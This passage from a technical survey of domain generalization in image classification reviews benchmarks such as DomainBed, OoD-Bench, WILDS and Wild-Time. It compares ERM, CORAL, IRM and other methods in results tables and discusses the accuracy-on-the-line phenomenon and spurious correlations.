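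On Colored MNIST, whether IRM appears to work depends on the model-selection rule. With test-domain validation, IRM averaged 67.7% and ERM 57.8%. With training-domain validation, IRM averaged 52.0% and ERM 51.5%, and both scored about 10% in the domain where the link between colour and label is reversed. A network that relies on colour does best on held-out training data, so training-domain validation selects the models that IRM is meant to avoid.

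### Tuned ERM in DomainBed

Averaged over all seven datasets, the methods scored as follows under each selection rule.

| Method | Training-domain | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| Group DRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |

CORAL had the highest average under all three rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that no method beat ERM by more than one point, but in their table CORAL beats ERM by 1.8 points with leave-one-domain-out validation. They found none of the improvements over ERM statistically significant. IRM trails ERM under training-domain validation almost entirely because of DomainNet, where IRM scored 33.9% and ERM scored 40.9%.

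Leave-one-domain-out validation did worse than training-domain validation, even though it imitates the actual task. For ERM, more than half of the difference is due to Colored MNIST. That dataset has only three domains, so holding out one for testing and another for validation leaves only one for training.

ERM also compared well with the best results in earlier papers, scoring higher on Rotated MNIST (98.0% to 97.2%), VLCS (77.5% to 75.9%) and OfficeHome (66.5% to 65.5%) but lower on PACS (85.5% to 87.8%). This comparison isn't entirely fair to the older methods, since some of those papers used the smaller ResNet-18. In DomainBed, replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised ERM's average from 62.8% to 66.6%, about four times the gain from replacing ERM with CORAL. Comparing all methods on the same network therefore gives better evidence. The 87.8% on PACS came from RSC, a method that makes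 a network do without its most active features, and RSC scored only 85.2% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran it.

Part of the agreement between methods follows from their design. With a penalty weight near zero, many of them turn into ERM, so a thorough search should rarely leave them far behind it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also stress that their negative result holds only for their setting, and they doubt that the datasets are realistic. Someone who wanted to classify cartoons could simply label a few. (WOODS, a later benchmark, applies many of the same methods to time series.)

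### Diversity shift and correlation shift

An average over seven datasets could hide that a method helps with one kind of shift and hurts with another. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes diversity shift from correlation shift. In diversity shift, some features occur in only one of the training and test distributions, such as a drawing style missing from the training data. In correlation shift, a feature occurs in both distributions but is related to the label differently in each. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a generalization of covariate shift.

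Let z be a feature that doesn't determine the label, such as the background, and let p and q be its training and test distributions. S contains the values of z that occur in only one distribution and T the values that occur in both. The measures are

D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

D_div and D_cor both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose half the pictures show grass and half show sand, in both training and test. In training, 90% of the animals on grass are cows and 90% of those on sand are camels, but in the test both figures are 30%. Then D_cor is 0.6 and D_div is 0. If all the test pictures showed snow instead, D_div would be 1 and D_cor would be 0.

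Nobody knows the relevant features of real images in advance, so Ye and colleagues trained a network to tell training images from test images, given their labels, and estimated p and q from the features it learned. PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita had mostly diversity shift, and Colored MNIST had mostly correlation shift. ImageNetV2 showed some correlation shift relative to ImageNet, even though people can hardly see a difference between the two.

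Ye and colleagues then compared ERM with 15 other methods, using ResNet-18 for everything except Colored MNIST. No method was consistently better than ERM on both kinds of shift. On four datasets with diversity shift, RSC averaged 71.1% and ERM 70.5%. They selected models for these datasets by training-domain validation, except on the tumour dataset Camelyon17, where they used a separate shifted validation set. On the datasets with correlation shift, the largest gains over ERM came on Colored MNIST, where IRM scored 60.2% and ERM 29.9%. On CelebA, ERM scored 87.2% and IRM 85.4%. They used test-domain validation for both Colored MNIST and CelebA.

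Their ranking of methods is less reliable than these scores. A method gains a point whenever its accuracy is above ERM's error bar, and on PACS that error bar was 0.0. CORAL's 81.6%, with an uncertainty of 0.6, therefore counted as a win over ERM's 81.5%. Ye and colleagues also caution that a larger measured shift isn't necessarily a harder one. (Some researchers doubt that most of these datasets test spurious correlations at all.)

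### What the pretrained network already knows

Nearly all these experiments start from a network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, so a test on photographs doesn't test an unfamiliar style. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured the effect by training only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. On PACS photographs this scored 97.7%, compared with 97.4% for training the whole network. On PACS sketches it scored 45.9%, compared with 77.1%. On OfficeHome, training only the last layer scored higher on average, 67.9% to 65.5%, so the training domains had added little to what the network had already learned from ImageNet.

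Yu and colleagues then used networks pretrained on images without labels. With one such method, MoCo-v2, training only the last layer scored 43.4% on OfficeHome, and training the whole network scored 57.3%. They recommend comparing methods with this kind of pretraining or none at all. Pretraining without labels reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the network has still seen ImageNet's photographs. The earlier advantage of training only the last layer could also have another cause, because further training can damage features that were already good.

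They also recommend testing each model on several domains. DomainBed tunes a method separately for every test domain, which makes it possible to fit the settings to that domain. On three domains of NICO++, choosing settings by test accuracy raised average accuracy by 1.26 points when each domain had its own settings, but by only 0.72 points when all three shared the same settings.

NICO++ suits this kind of test because it is large and consists entirely of photographs. Its domains are contexts, and the public part has six (autumn, rock, dim light, grass, outdoors and water), with 88,866 images in 60 classes. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), the full collection has 200,000 images, and its creators proposed measures of covariate and concept shift and used them to show that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range.

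Yu and colleagues reran ten methods with these changes and training-domain validation. The table gives averages over PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, NICO++ and DomainNet.

| Method | ResNet-50, labelled ImageNet | ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | ViT-B/16, MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.6% | 65.7% | 71.8% |
| CORAL | 70.9% | 67.8% | 71.9% |
| IRM | 67.5% | 65.5% | 71.6% |
| Group DRO | 67.6% | 64.9% | 71.3% |
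| Fishr | 70.2% | 65.4% | 71.8% |
| RSC | 69.0% | 67.9% | 72.0% |
| SWAD | 72.9% | 69.0% | 73.8% |

RSC is below ERM in the old setting and above it in both new ones. Fishr, which aligns gradients across domains, loses its lead. SWAD is two to three points ahead of ERM in every setting. It looks for a flat minimum, a solution where small changes to the network's weights hardly raise the loss, rather than trying to make domains alike. Its lead is the best evidence so far that a training method can beat ERM, although SWAD's creators reported its score in the old setting themselves. With the vision transformer, the other methods are within 0.6 points of ERM, except for one that apparently failed to train properly on two datasets.

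### Several shifts at once

A new camera site may bring unfamiliar scenery and a different mix of animals at the same time. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, tested 26 methods and models on 168 pairs of training and test data, in more than 100,000 experiments. Most pairs come from datasets with labelled attributes, which the researchers used to create the shifts. In one dataset of simple shapes, for example, nearly all the training squares can be red and nearly all the hearts blue (a spurious correlation), while purple backgrounds appear only in the test data (an unseen value). The study also includes values that are rare in training.

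Combined shifts were harder on average than single ones. Spurious correlation was the hardest, and adding other shifts to it made almost no difference. The table shows average accuracy for ResNet-18, trained from scratch or pretrained on ImageNet. Tuning used held-out training data for the attribute datasets and the official validation sets for the other three, which contain wildlife, satellite and tumour images.

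| Method | Attribute data, from scratch | Attribute data, pretrained | Other data, from scratch | Other data, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| RandAugment | 71.5% | 85.3% | 51.9% | 68.3% |
| AutoAugment | 69.7% | 85.9% | 52.2% | 70.3% |
| Group DRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |
| IRM | 59.8% | 80.3% | 39.5% | 57.9% |

RandAugment and AutoAugment apply general-purpose changes to the training images, such as rotation and colour shifts. Jeon and colleagues conclude that such augmentation works best overall, but on the wildlife, satellite and tumour images it helped only pretrained networks. Pretraining improved ERM by 19 points on the attribute data, far more than any change of method did.

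They also conclude that methods that help with one shift tend to help with others, whereas in OoD-Bench the methods that did best on one kind of shift fell behind on the other. Augmentation may explain the difference, since it gave the most consistent gains in the 2025 study, while OoD-Bench used the same augmentation for every method.

### Methods and ERM in 2026

DomainBed's procedure is still in use. For example, *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses ResNet-50 and selects models by training-domain validation. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) lists recent scores under the same selection rule, averaged over PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and DomainNet.

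| Method | Backbone | Average accuracy, training-domain validation |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | ResNet-50 | 59.8% |
| CORAL | ResNet-50 | 58.1% |
| SAGM | ResNet-50 | 61.9% |
| ERM | DeiT-S/16 | 61.9% |
| GMoE | DeiT-S/16 | 64.2% |
| MESSI | DeiT-S/16 | 66.2% |

MESSI, Nguyen and colleagues' own method, divides the work among several small "expert" networks and aligns features only between the domains that an expert handles. It beats ERM by 4.3 points with the same backbone, but part of this gain comes from the experts rather than the alignment. On PACS, ERM scored 86.2%, the experts without alignment 89.1% and the full method 90.9%. With a ResNet-50, training MESSI took about 12 times as long as training ERM.

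CORAL's score shows how uncertain such comparisons are. On the same four datasets, with the same backbone and selection rule, DomainBed's 2021 results average 61.0% for CORAL and 59.8% for ERM, so CORAL led by 1.2 points there but trailed by 1.7 in the other set of experiments. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports a larger discrepancy, also with ResNet-50. On Terra Incognita, the published scores are 46.1% for ERM and 56.4% for a variant called IB-ERM, but the paper's reruns gave 49.0% and 50.3%, cutting IB-ERM's lead from about ten points to about one. Different selection rules could explain much of this change, since test-domain validation alone raised ERM's score on this dataset by 6.9 points in DomainBed.

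The ERM baseline has also improved. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) reports that Teterwak and colleagues made ERM considerably stronger with better pretrained networks and modern training procedures. A new method therefore has to beat a well-trained ERM on the same backbone. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) reports that combining several trained models does beat it. However, the versions it describes use 18 models from the hyperparameter search, either averaging their weights or combining their predictions.

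## WILDS and Wild-Time, shifts across hospitals, cameras, regions and years

WILDS, a benchmark by Koh and colleagues, has ten datasets, six of which contain images. Its shifts are more realistic than the one in DomainBed's PACS test, where a classifier trained on photographs and cartoons has to recognize sketches. In one WILDS dataset, for example, a tumour detector is trained on images from three hospitals and then used at another. Methods built for shift mostly failed to beat ERM here too. The largest improvement, on the tumour images, came from varying the colours in training and from also training on unlabelled images from the new hospital.

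### Choosing the datasets

Koh and colleagues worked with experts in each field and set three conditions. The shift had to occur in real use, and the split and metric had to suit the application. The shift also had to make standard models perform much worse. Finally, the training data had to come from several labelled domains, so that a method could in principle learn what varies between them.

The preferred in-distribution (ID) reference in WILDS is a mixed model like the one for wheat, but for datasets with many randomly split domains, WILDS uses held-out data from the training domains.

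The second condition ruled out some datasets with obvious differences between groups. One dataset, from the New York police, was used to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Accuracy varied widely by race and location, but models trained specifically on the groups with the worst results did no better on them, so the shift did not cause the variation. Koh and colleagues suspect that the data are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

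They also left out a set of driving scenes, in which a model had to name the types of object present, because changes in weather, time and place didn't substantially lower performance. David, Kundaje and colleagues, in *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*, the slides for a talk on WILDS, attribute the small difference in performance between day and night to sufficiently diverse training data. Because WILDS includes only shifts that lower performance, we can't use its results to estimate how often real shifts do so.

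### Camelyon17, tumours at a new hospital

Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, with ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into patches of 96 × 96 pixels, and the task is to predict whether the central 32 × 32 pixels contain any tumour. Three hospitals supply 302,436 patches for training, a fourth supplies 34,904 for validation and a fifth supplies 85,054 for testing. The researchers chose the fifth hospital for testing because its patches looked the most distinctive. Earlier work suggests that the hospitals differ mainly in how they stain the tissue.

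The metric is average accuracy, which is reasonable because half the patches in each split contain tumour. Most tissue on a real slide is usually normal, so the score doesn't directly measure clinical performance.

A DenseNet-121 (a standard convolutional network) trained from scratch with ERM scored 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the validation hospital and 70.3% at the test hospital. The first figure is probably slightly inflated, because the held-out patches come from the same slides as the training patches and neighbouring patches overlap, so parts of the held-out images may also appear in the training set.

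To check whether the test hospital's images were harder to classify, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, recovering about half of the loss, so much of the loss came from the model's unfamiliarity with that hospital's images. Training on more slides might have recovered more.

### How much a random seed changes

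The random seed determines the random parts of training, such as a network's initial weights. Ten ERM runs on Camelyon17 that differed only in their seed had a standard deviation of 6.4 points at the test hospital. Two research groups that unknowingly tested the same method under different names could therefore report different averages. The table gives the probability that these averages differ by more than five points, assuming that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

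| Runs per group | Probability of a gap above 5 points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 10 | 8% |

A five-point improvement from a single run is therefore almost worthless as evidence, and one from three runs is not much better. Koh and colleagues ask for ten runs on Camelyon17 and three on the other datasets.

Even ten runs are too few to settle some of the comparisons. ERM's average of 70.3% is 1.9 points above group DRO's, but the standard error of that difference is about 3.1 points. ERM's lead of 6.1 points over IRM is just under two standard errors. Only CORAL, at 59.5%, is clearly worse than ERM.

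Choosing a method by its score at a separate validation hospital can still lead to a poor choice for the test hospital. CORAL and IRM both averaged 86.2% at the validation hospital, compared with 84.9% for ERM, but they were the two methods that did worst at the test hospital. Running more seeds averages out the randomness in training but not the effect of which hospital is chosen.

*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reran the ERM baseline and found a similar pattern. One network scored 96.6% on held-out patches from the training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two hospitals. The network was chosen by its accuracy at the training hospitals, so both lower scores come from hospitals that were not used to train or select it.

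### iWildCam, animals at new camera sites

iWildCam extends the camera-trap experiment of Beery and colleagues from 20 sites to 323, in several countries. Koh and colleagues assigned the cameras to the splits at random. The training set has 129,809 pictures from 243 cameras, the validation set 14,961 from another 32, and the test set 42,791 from the remaining 48. An ID test set contains pictures from the training cameras on other days. There are 182 classes, one of which is "empty", for pictures without an animal.

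About a third of the pictures are empty, and many species are rare, so a model can reach a high accuracy while missing the endangered animals that ecologists most want to count. The metric is therefore macro F1. For one species, the F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's "ocelot" answers that are right, with recall, the share of the ocelots that it finds:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

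If a test set has 60 ocelots and a model answers "ocelot" 50 times and is right 30 times, its precision is 60%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is about 55%. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all classes, so a species with ten pictures counts as much as one with 10,000.

The size of the performance drop depends heavily on the metric. At new cameras, the macro F1 of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 trained with ERM fell from 47.0% to 31.0%, but its average accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. The model still handled the common classes fairly well and failed mostly on the rare ones.

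The exact size of the drop is less certain. At the validation cameras, which are also new to the model, macro F1 was 37.4%, higher than at the test cameras, but accuracy was lower, at 62.7%. The two groups of cameras were split at random and differ in their species and share of empty pictures. Koh and colleagues expect the gap to remain in a stricter comparison with training data from the test cameras, but they didn't run one.

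### FMoW, satellite images by year and region

In FMoW (Functional Map of the World), a model classifies satellite images into 62 types of building or land use, such as shopping malls and road bridges. The training set has 76,863 images from before 2013, the validation set has images from 2013 to 2015, and the test set has 22,108 images from 2016 onwards. All the sets cover the same five regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania), but at different locations.

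The shift across years is a domain generalization problem, because the model never trains on the later years. The shift across regions is a subpopulation shift, since all the test regions also appear in training and the aim is to do well on each of them. The metric is accuracy in the region where the model does worst, because people who use such maps, for example in humanitarian work, also need them to be reliable in places with little data.

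ERM's average accuracy fell from 59.7% on earlier images to 53.0% on later ones, while its worst-region accuracy fell from 58.3% to 32.3%. The worst region on the later images was Africa, which had been one of the two best on the earlier images, at 69.1%. Testing only on earlier images would not have revealed the weakness in Africa, and averaging across regions on the later images would have mostly hidden it.

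Koh and colleagues note that the mix of classes is different in Africa, with fewer recreational facilities and more single homes. But this difference can't fully explain the result unless the mix within Africa also changed, because the model did well there on earlier images. They also suggest that African infrastructure may have changed more over the period.

Some of the later images may also be harder to classify. When half of the training images came from 2013 or later, with the training set size unchanged, worst-region accuracy on the later images was 48.6%. By this comparison, the shift accounts for about 16 of the 26 points lost.

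### CORAL, IRM and group DRO against ERM

The table compares ERM with three methods from DomainBed. The ID scores for Camelyon17 and iWildCam come from held-out data, and those for FMoW come from the model trained on a mix of years.

| Dataset | Metric | ERM, ID | ERM, OOD | CORAL, OOD | IRM, OOD | Group DRO, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Average accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
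| iWildCam | Macro F1 | 47.0% | 31.0% | 32.8% | 15.1% | 23.9% |
| FMoW | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6% | 32.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 30.8% |

Only CORAL beat ERM on any of these datasets, by 1.8 points on iWildCam over three runs. On Camelyon17 and FMoW, tuning on the validation data selected the weakest penalty available for both CORAL and IRM, which made them as close to ERM as the search allowed. Some iWildCam cameras took very few pictures, and Koh and colleagues suspect that IRM performed so poorly there because the usual way of estimating its penalty goes wrong on such small domains.

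Group DRO did help on one text dataset, where the task is to recognize toxic comments, raising accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%. The groups are comments that mention particular identities. Reweighting can help here, as it can in Waterbirds, because all the groups occur in training, whereas a new hospital has no training examples to reweight.

WILDS selects models on domains that are in neither the training nor the test set, such as the fourth hospital. In DomainBed, selecting models on a held-out domain worked less well than selecting them on the training domains, but in WILDS it worked as well or better. Koh and colleagues think this may be because the WILDS datasets tend to have more domains, and these differ less from each other than cartoons do from photographs.

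### Unlabelled images in WILDS 2.0

A hospital that wants to use a tumour detector usually has plenty of its own slides but no labels for them. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added unlabelled data to eight of the ten datasets and left the labelled sets unchanged. Their experiments used unlabelled patches from the test hospital for Camelyon17 and unlabelled images from the test years for FMoW. For iWildCam, they had no unlabelled images from the test cameras, so they used 819,120 from 3,215 other cameras.

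They tested six ways of using these images:

- CORAL and DANN make the features of labelled and unlabelled images alike. DANN does this by training against a second classifier that tries to tell them apart.
- Pseudo-Label trains the network on its own predictions for the unlabelled images.
- FixMatch does the same, but predicts from a lightly altered copy of an image and trains on a heavily altered one.
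- Noisy Student first trains a "teacher" network fully on the labelled data. The teacher's predictions then serve as labels for a "student".
- SwAV is a form of pretraining without labels. It sorts images into clusters and teaches the network to put altered copies of an image in the same one.

All methods used the same augmentation except ERM in the first row. The last row shows an ERM model trained with the true labels of the additional images.

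| Method | Camelyon17, accuracy | iWildCam, macro F1 | FMoW, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM without augmentation | 70.8% | 30.6% | 33.7% |
| ERM | 82.0% | 32.2% | 34.8% |
| CORAL | 77.9% | 27.9% | 34.1% |
| DANN | 68.4% | 31.9% | 34.6% |
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7% | 30.3% | 33.7% |
| FixMatch | 71.0% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Noisy Student | 86.7% | 32.1% | 37.8% |
| SwAV | 91.4% | 29.0% | 36.3% |
| ERM with all labels | – | 44.0% | 58.7% |

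On Camelyon17, augmentation alone added 11 points. The augmentation includes random colour changes that imitate differences in staining, so the gain depends partly on knowing what kind of shift to expect. WILDS therefore has a separate leaderboard track for Camelyon17 entries that use colour augmentation or pretrained networks.

SwAV added another nine points, bringing accuracy close to its 92.3% at familiar hospitals. It also reduced the standard deviation between runs from 7.4 points to 2.0, which makes the result much more reliable than most on this dataset. But SwAV's pretraining included tissue from the test hospital, so its score measures adaptation to a known hospital rather than performance at a sixth, unseen one.

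FixMatch and Noisy Student both train on predicted labels, but on Camelyon17 FixMatch scored 11 points below ERM and Noisy Student almost five points above it. FixMatch predicts labels from the start of training, when the network is still inaccurate, and keeps changing them. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that these constant changes hurt its performance.

None of the six methods beat ERM on iWildCam. Adding the true labels of the extra images raised macro F1 by almost 12 points, so those images do contain useful information. On FMoW, true labels raised worst-region accuracy by 24 points, while Noisy Student raised it by only three without them. To check their code, Sagawa and colleagues ran the same methods on DomainNet, where the shift is from photographs to sketches. All but CORAL beat ERM there, so success on that kind of shift is a poor guide to performance on these datasets.

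### Wild-Time and the effect of years

FMoW mixes the effects of time and region, whereas *Wild-Time* (2022) focuses on time. It has six tasks from five datasets, two of which contain images. In Yearbook, a model predicts gender from portraits in American school yearbooks, where hairstyles, clothing and photography change over the decades. FMoW-Time uses satellite images from the same source as the WILDS version. Models are trained on data up to a certain year and tested on later data.

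*Wild-Time* compares 13 approaches, including invariant learning, self-supervised learning, combinations of several models, and continual learning, which updates a model as new data arrive while trying to preserve what it learned before. All six tasks showed a large gap between ID and OOD performance, and no approach was consistently more robust than ERM. This is especially disappointing for continual learning, which is designed for data that arrive in order.

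Later data can also be harder in themselves, and the FMoW experiments in WILDS allow a rough estimate of this effect. Average accuracy was 59.7% on images from before 2013, 53.0% on the whole later test set and 48.1% on its last year, 2017. The model trained on a mix of years scored 54.3% on 2017. About six of the 11.6 points lost by that year are therefore due to the shift, and the rest may come from harder images. Koh and colleagues found that accuracy declined gradually, with no sudden drop when a new satellite sensor came into use in 2014, so the sensor is probably not the main cause.

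### Fine-tuned CLIP models in 2025 and 2026

Two recent papers start from CLIP, which was pretrained on far more varied data than the ImageNet-pretrained networks in WILDS. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that zero-shot CLIP does poorly on iWildCam and FMoW, but not on the ImageNet variants. This may be because web captions rarely name a black-fronted duiker or describe a town from above. Fine-tuning on the labelled training images brought large gains.

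The paper's own method, SAE-FT, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal signals into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Among the fine-tuning methods compared, SAE-FT had the highest OOD macro F1 on iWildCam. It also had the highest worst-region accuracy on FMoW, but a simpler baseline with an L2 penalty, which penalizes squared differences, matched it there. SAE-FT clearly beat this baseline only on iWildCam, where CLIP has more to learn.

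*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) instead limits how far fine-tuning can change the function that CLIP computes, and reports better robustness on FMoW with four CLIP encoders. Its scores are hard to compare with the others because the FMoW setup it describes, with over 340,000 training images and a test on 17 held-out countries, doesn't match the official split. It also reports ordinary accuracy on both datasets, which didn't reflect most of ERM's losses on rare animals and in Africa.

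Both papers change the pretraining and the training method together, so a higher score than ERM's in the original WILDS experiments doesn't show that the method is better. The main WILDS leaderboard avoids this problem by limiting entries to the standard networks and no outside data, and lists other entries separately. Jeon and colleagues separated pretraining from the training method in their study of concurrent shifts, and found that pretraining combined with augmentation helped far more than IRM or group DRO on wildlife, satellite and tumour images.

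## Whether accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy under shift

On many benchmarks, out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy rises almost linearly with in-distribution (ID) accuracy, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Where it holds, an engineer who has no labelled pictures from the next hospital or camera site can choose the model with the highest ID accuracy. The pattern now looks like too little evidence to conclude, as some researchers did, that spurious correlations do little harm in practice. Many benchmarks may contain no shift that could reveal the harm, and in parts of their test sets, models with higher ID accuracy do worse.

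### One line for very different models

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how widely the pattern holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers, and older techniques such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours, which labels an image according to the training images most similar to it. They trained many of the models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each shift, they plotted every model's accuracy on an ID test set against its accuracy on a shifted one and fitted a line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

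| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects, rendered objects whose pose a model estimates | Other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
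| FMoW | Later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained networks | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Adjusting a model's settings, stopping its training early or giving it as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images changed its accuracy on both familiar and shifted data, but the linear relationship between the two stayed the same. Taori and colleagues likewise found that training on less of ImageNet doesn't change effective robustness.

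Earlier theory had promised much less. It limits the gap between the two accuracies to some distance d between the two distributions:

|acc_ID − acc_OOD| ≤ d

If d is 0.3, the bound allows a model with 80% ID accuracy to score anywhere from 50% to 100% under shift. A linear relationship between ID accuracy and accuracy under shift is consistent with the bound, but the bound gives no reason to expect one.

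Before fitting a line, Miller and colleagues transformed both accuracies with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a straight line on the ordinary scale can hold only over a limited range. The probit function removes this limit by stretching the scale near 0% and 100%. Suppose a shift lowers every model's transformed accuracy by 0.5. A model with 50% ID accuracy then scores 30.9% under shift, one with 84.1% scores 69.1%, and one with 97.7% scores 93.3%. These losses of 19, 15 and 4 percentage points mean that the models would lie on a curve if plotted on the ordinary scale. In the experiments, too, the models lay much closer to a line after the transformation. The logit function, which the 204-model study used, has nearly the same effect.

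### Pretrained models and broken lines

Pretraining on other images sometimes changes the line that relates a model's accuracy on familiar data to its accuracy under shift. After fine-tuning, networks pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line for CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW but followed a different one for iWildCam. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles help with images from new camera traps, but not with FMoW's satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead.

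ImageNet classifiers that were not trained on either CIFAR-10 or its rebuilt version were slightly less accurate on the rebuilt test set than on the original. Their drop in accuracy was smaller than that of models trained on CIFAR-10. Part of the usual drop therefore comes from fitting CIFAR-10's training data, and part comes from the new images being harder for current models, although people do about equally well on both sets.

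The clearest exception was Camelyon17, the tumour dataset from WILDS. At the test hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy scored between about 50%, which is no better than guessing, and 95%. This spread remained after averaging ten runs of each model to even out the effect of the random seed. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't restore the linear trend either, and strong augmentation only reduced the spread. One possible cause is that patches from the same slide resemble each other, so thousands of them may carry only as much information as far fewer independent images. When Miller and colleagues imitated this on CIFAR-10 by filling the test set with altered copies of a few images, OOD accuracy also varied more.

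Some corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C, broke the line as well. For Gaussian noise R² was only 0.44.

### A Gaussian model of the line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which the line appears. A picture is a list x of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the label, x follows a normal distribution with mean y·μ and standard deviation σ in every direction. The shift changes both parameters:

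μ′ = α·μ + β·Δ and σ′ = γ·σ

The number α changes the distance between the classes, and γ changes the amount of noise. Δ is a random direction, and β sets how far the class means move along it.

A linear classifier with weights θ answers with the sign of θ·x. Its ID accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)). Inserting the shifted parameters and applying Φ⁻¹ gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ)/‖θ‖

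The last fraction is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the random direction. When the number of dimensions d is large, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 1/√d. The second term is then close to zero, and all linear classifiers lie close to one line with slope α/γ. For d = 100,000, α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy should score about 81.5% under shift. In a simulation with these values, linear classifiers matched the predicted line, and so did nearest neighbours, which the proof doesn't cover.

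The model also gives a possible reason why the linear trend fails under Gaussian noise. Real images vary far more in some directions than in others, partly because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, but the noise in CIFAR-10-C is equally strong in all directions. Adding it therefore changes the shape of the distribution as well as its width. When Miller and colleagues instead used noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This is good evidence that covariance matters for this corruption, though it doesn't explain the spread on Camelyon17.

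The proof requires Δ to be independent of what the classifier has learned. A shift that reverses a spurious correlation violates this assumption, because the classifier has learned to rely on the feature that changes. In the Gaussian model, an adversary who knows the classifiers can choose a Δ that breaks the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy under shift. The theory therefore can't show that spurious correlations are harmless, because it excludes shifts that reverse them.

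### When a shift exposes a spurious correlation

Miller and colleagues interpreted the line cautiously, saying it was unclear whether better ID accuracy is the only or best way to improve OOD accuracy. Many others have gone further and read the line as evidence that spurious correlations are uncommon in practice, according to *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They reason that a network that recognizes cows by the grass gains accuracy ID and loses it OOD, so the line should slope downwards if such networks were common.

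Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the benchmarks are flawed because a shift reveals reliance on a spurious feature only if it makes that feature harmful enough. According to their earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, this happens only if the feature's link with the label reverses or its signal becomes weak enough relative to the noise.

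An invented example shows why "weak enough" matters. Let y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. A model measures the animal's shape, which has mean y, and the ground, which has mean m·y, both with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. It adds the shape score to w times the ground score and answers with the sign of the sum. Its accuracy is

accuracy = Φ( (1 + w·m) / √(1 + w²) )

In training m = 1, so the ground is as informative as the shape. The other columns show three possible shifts.

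| Weight w on the ground | ID, m = 1 | Weaker link, m = 0.5 | No link, m = 0 | Reversed link, m = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 85.6% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

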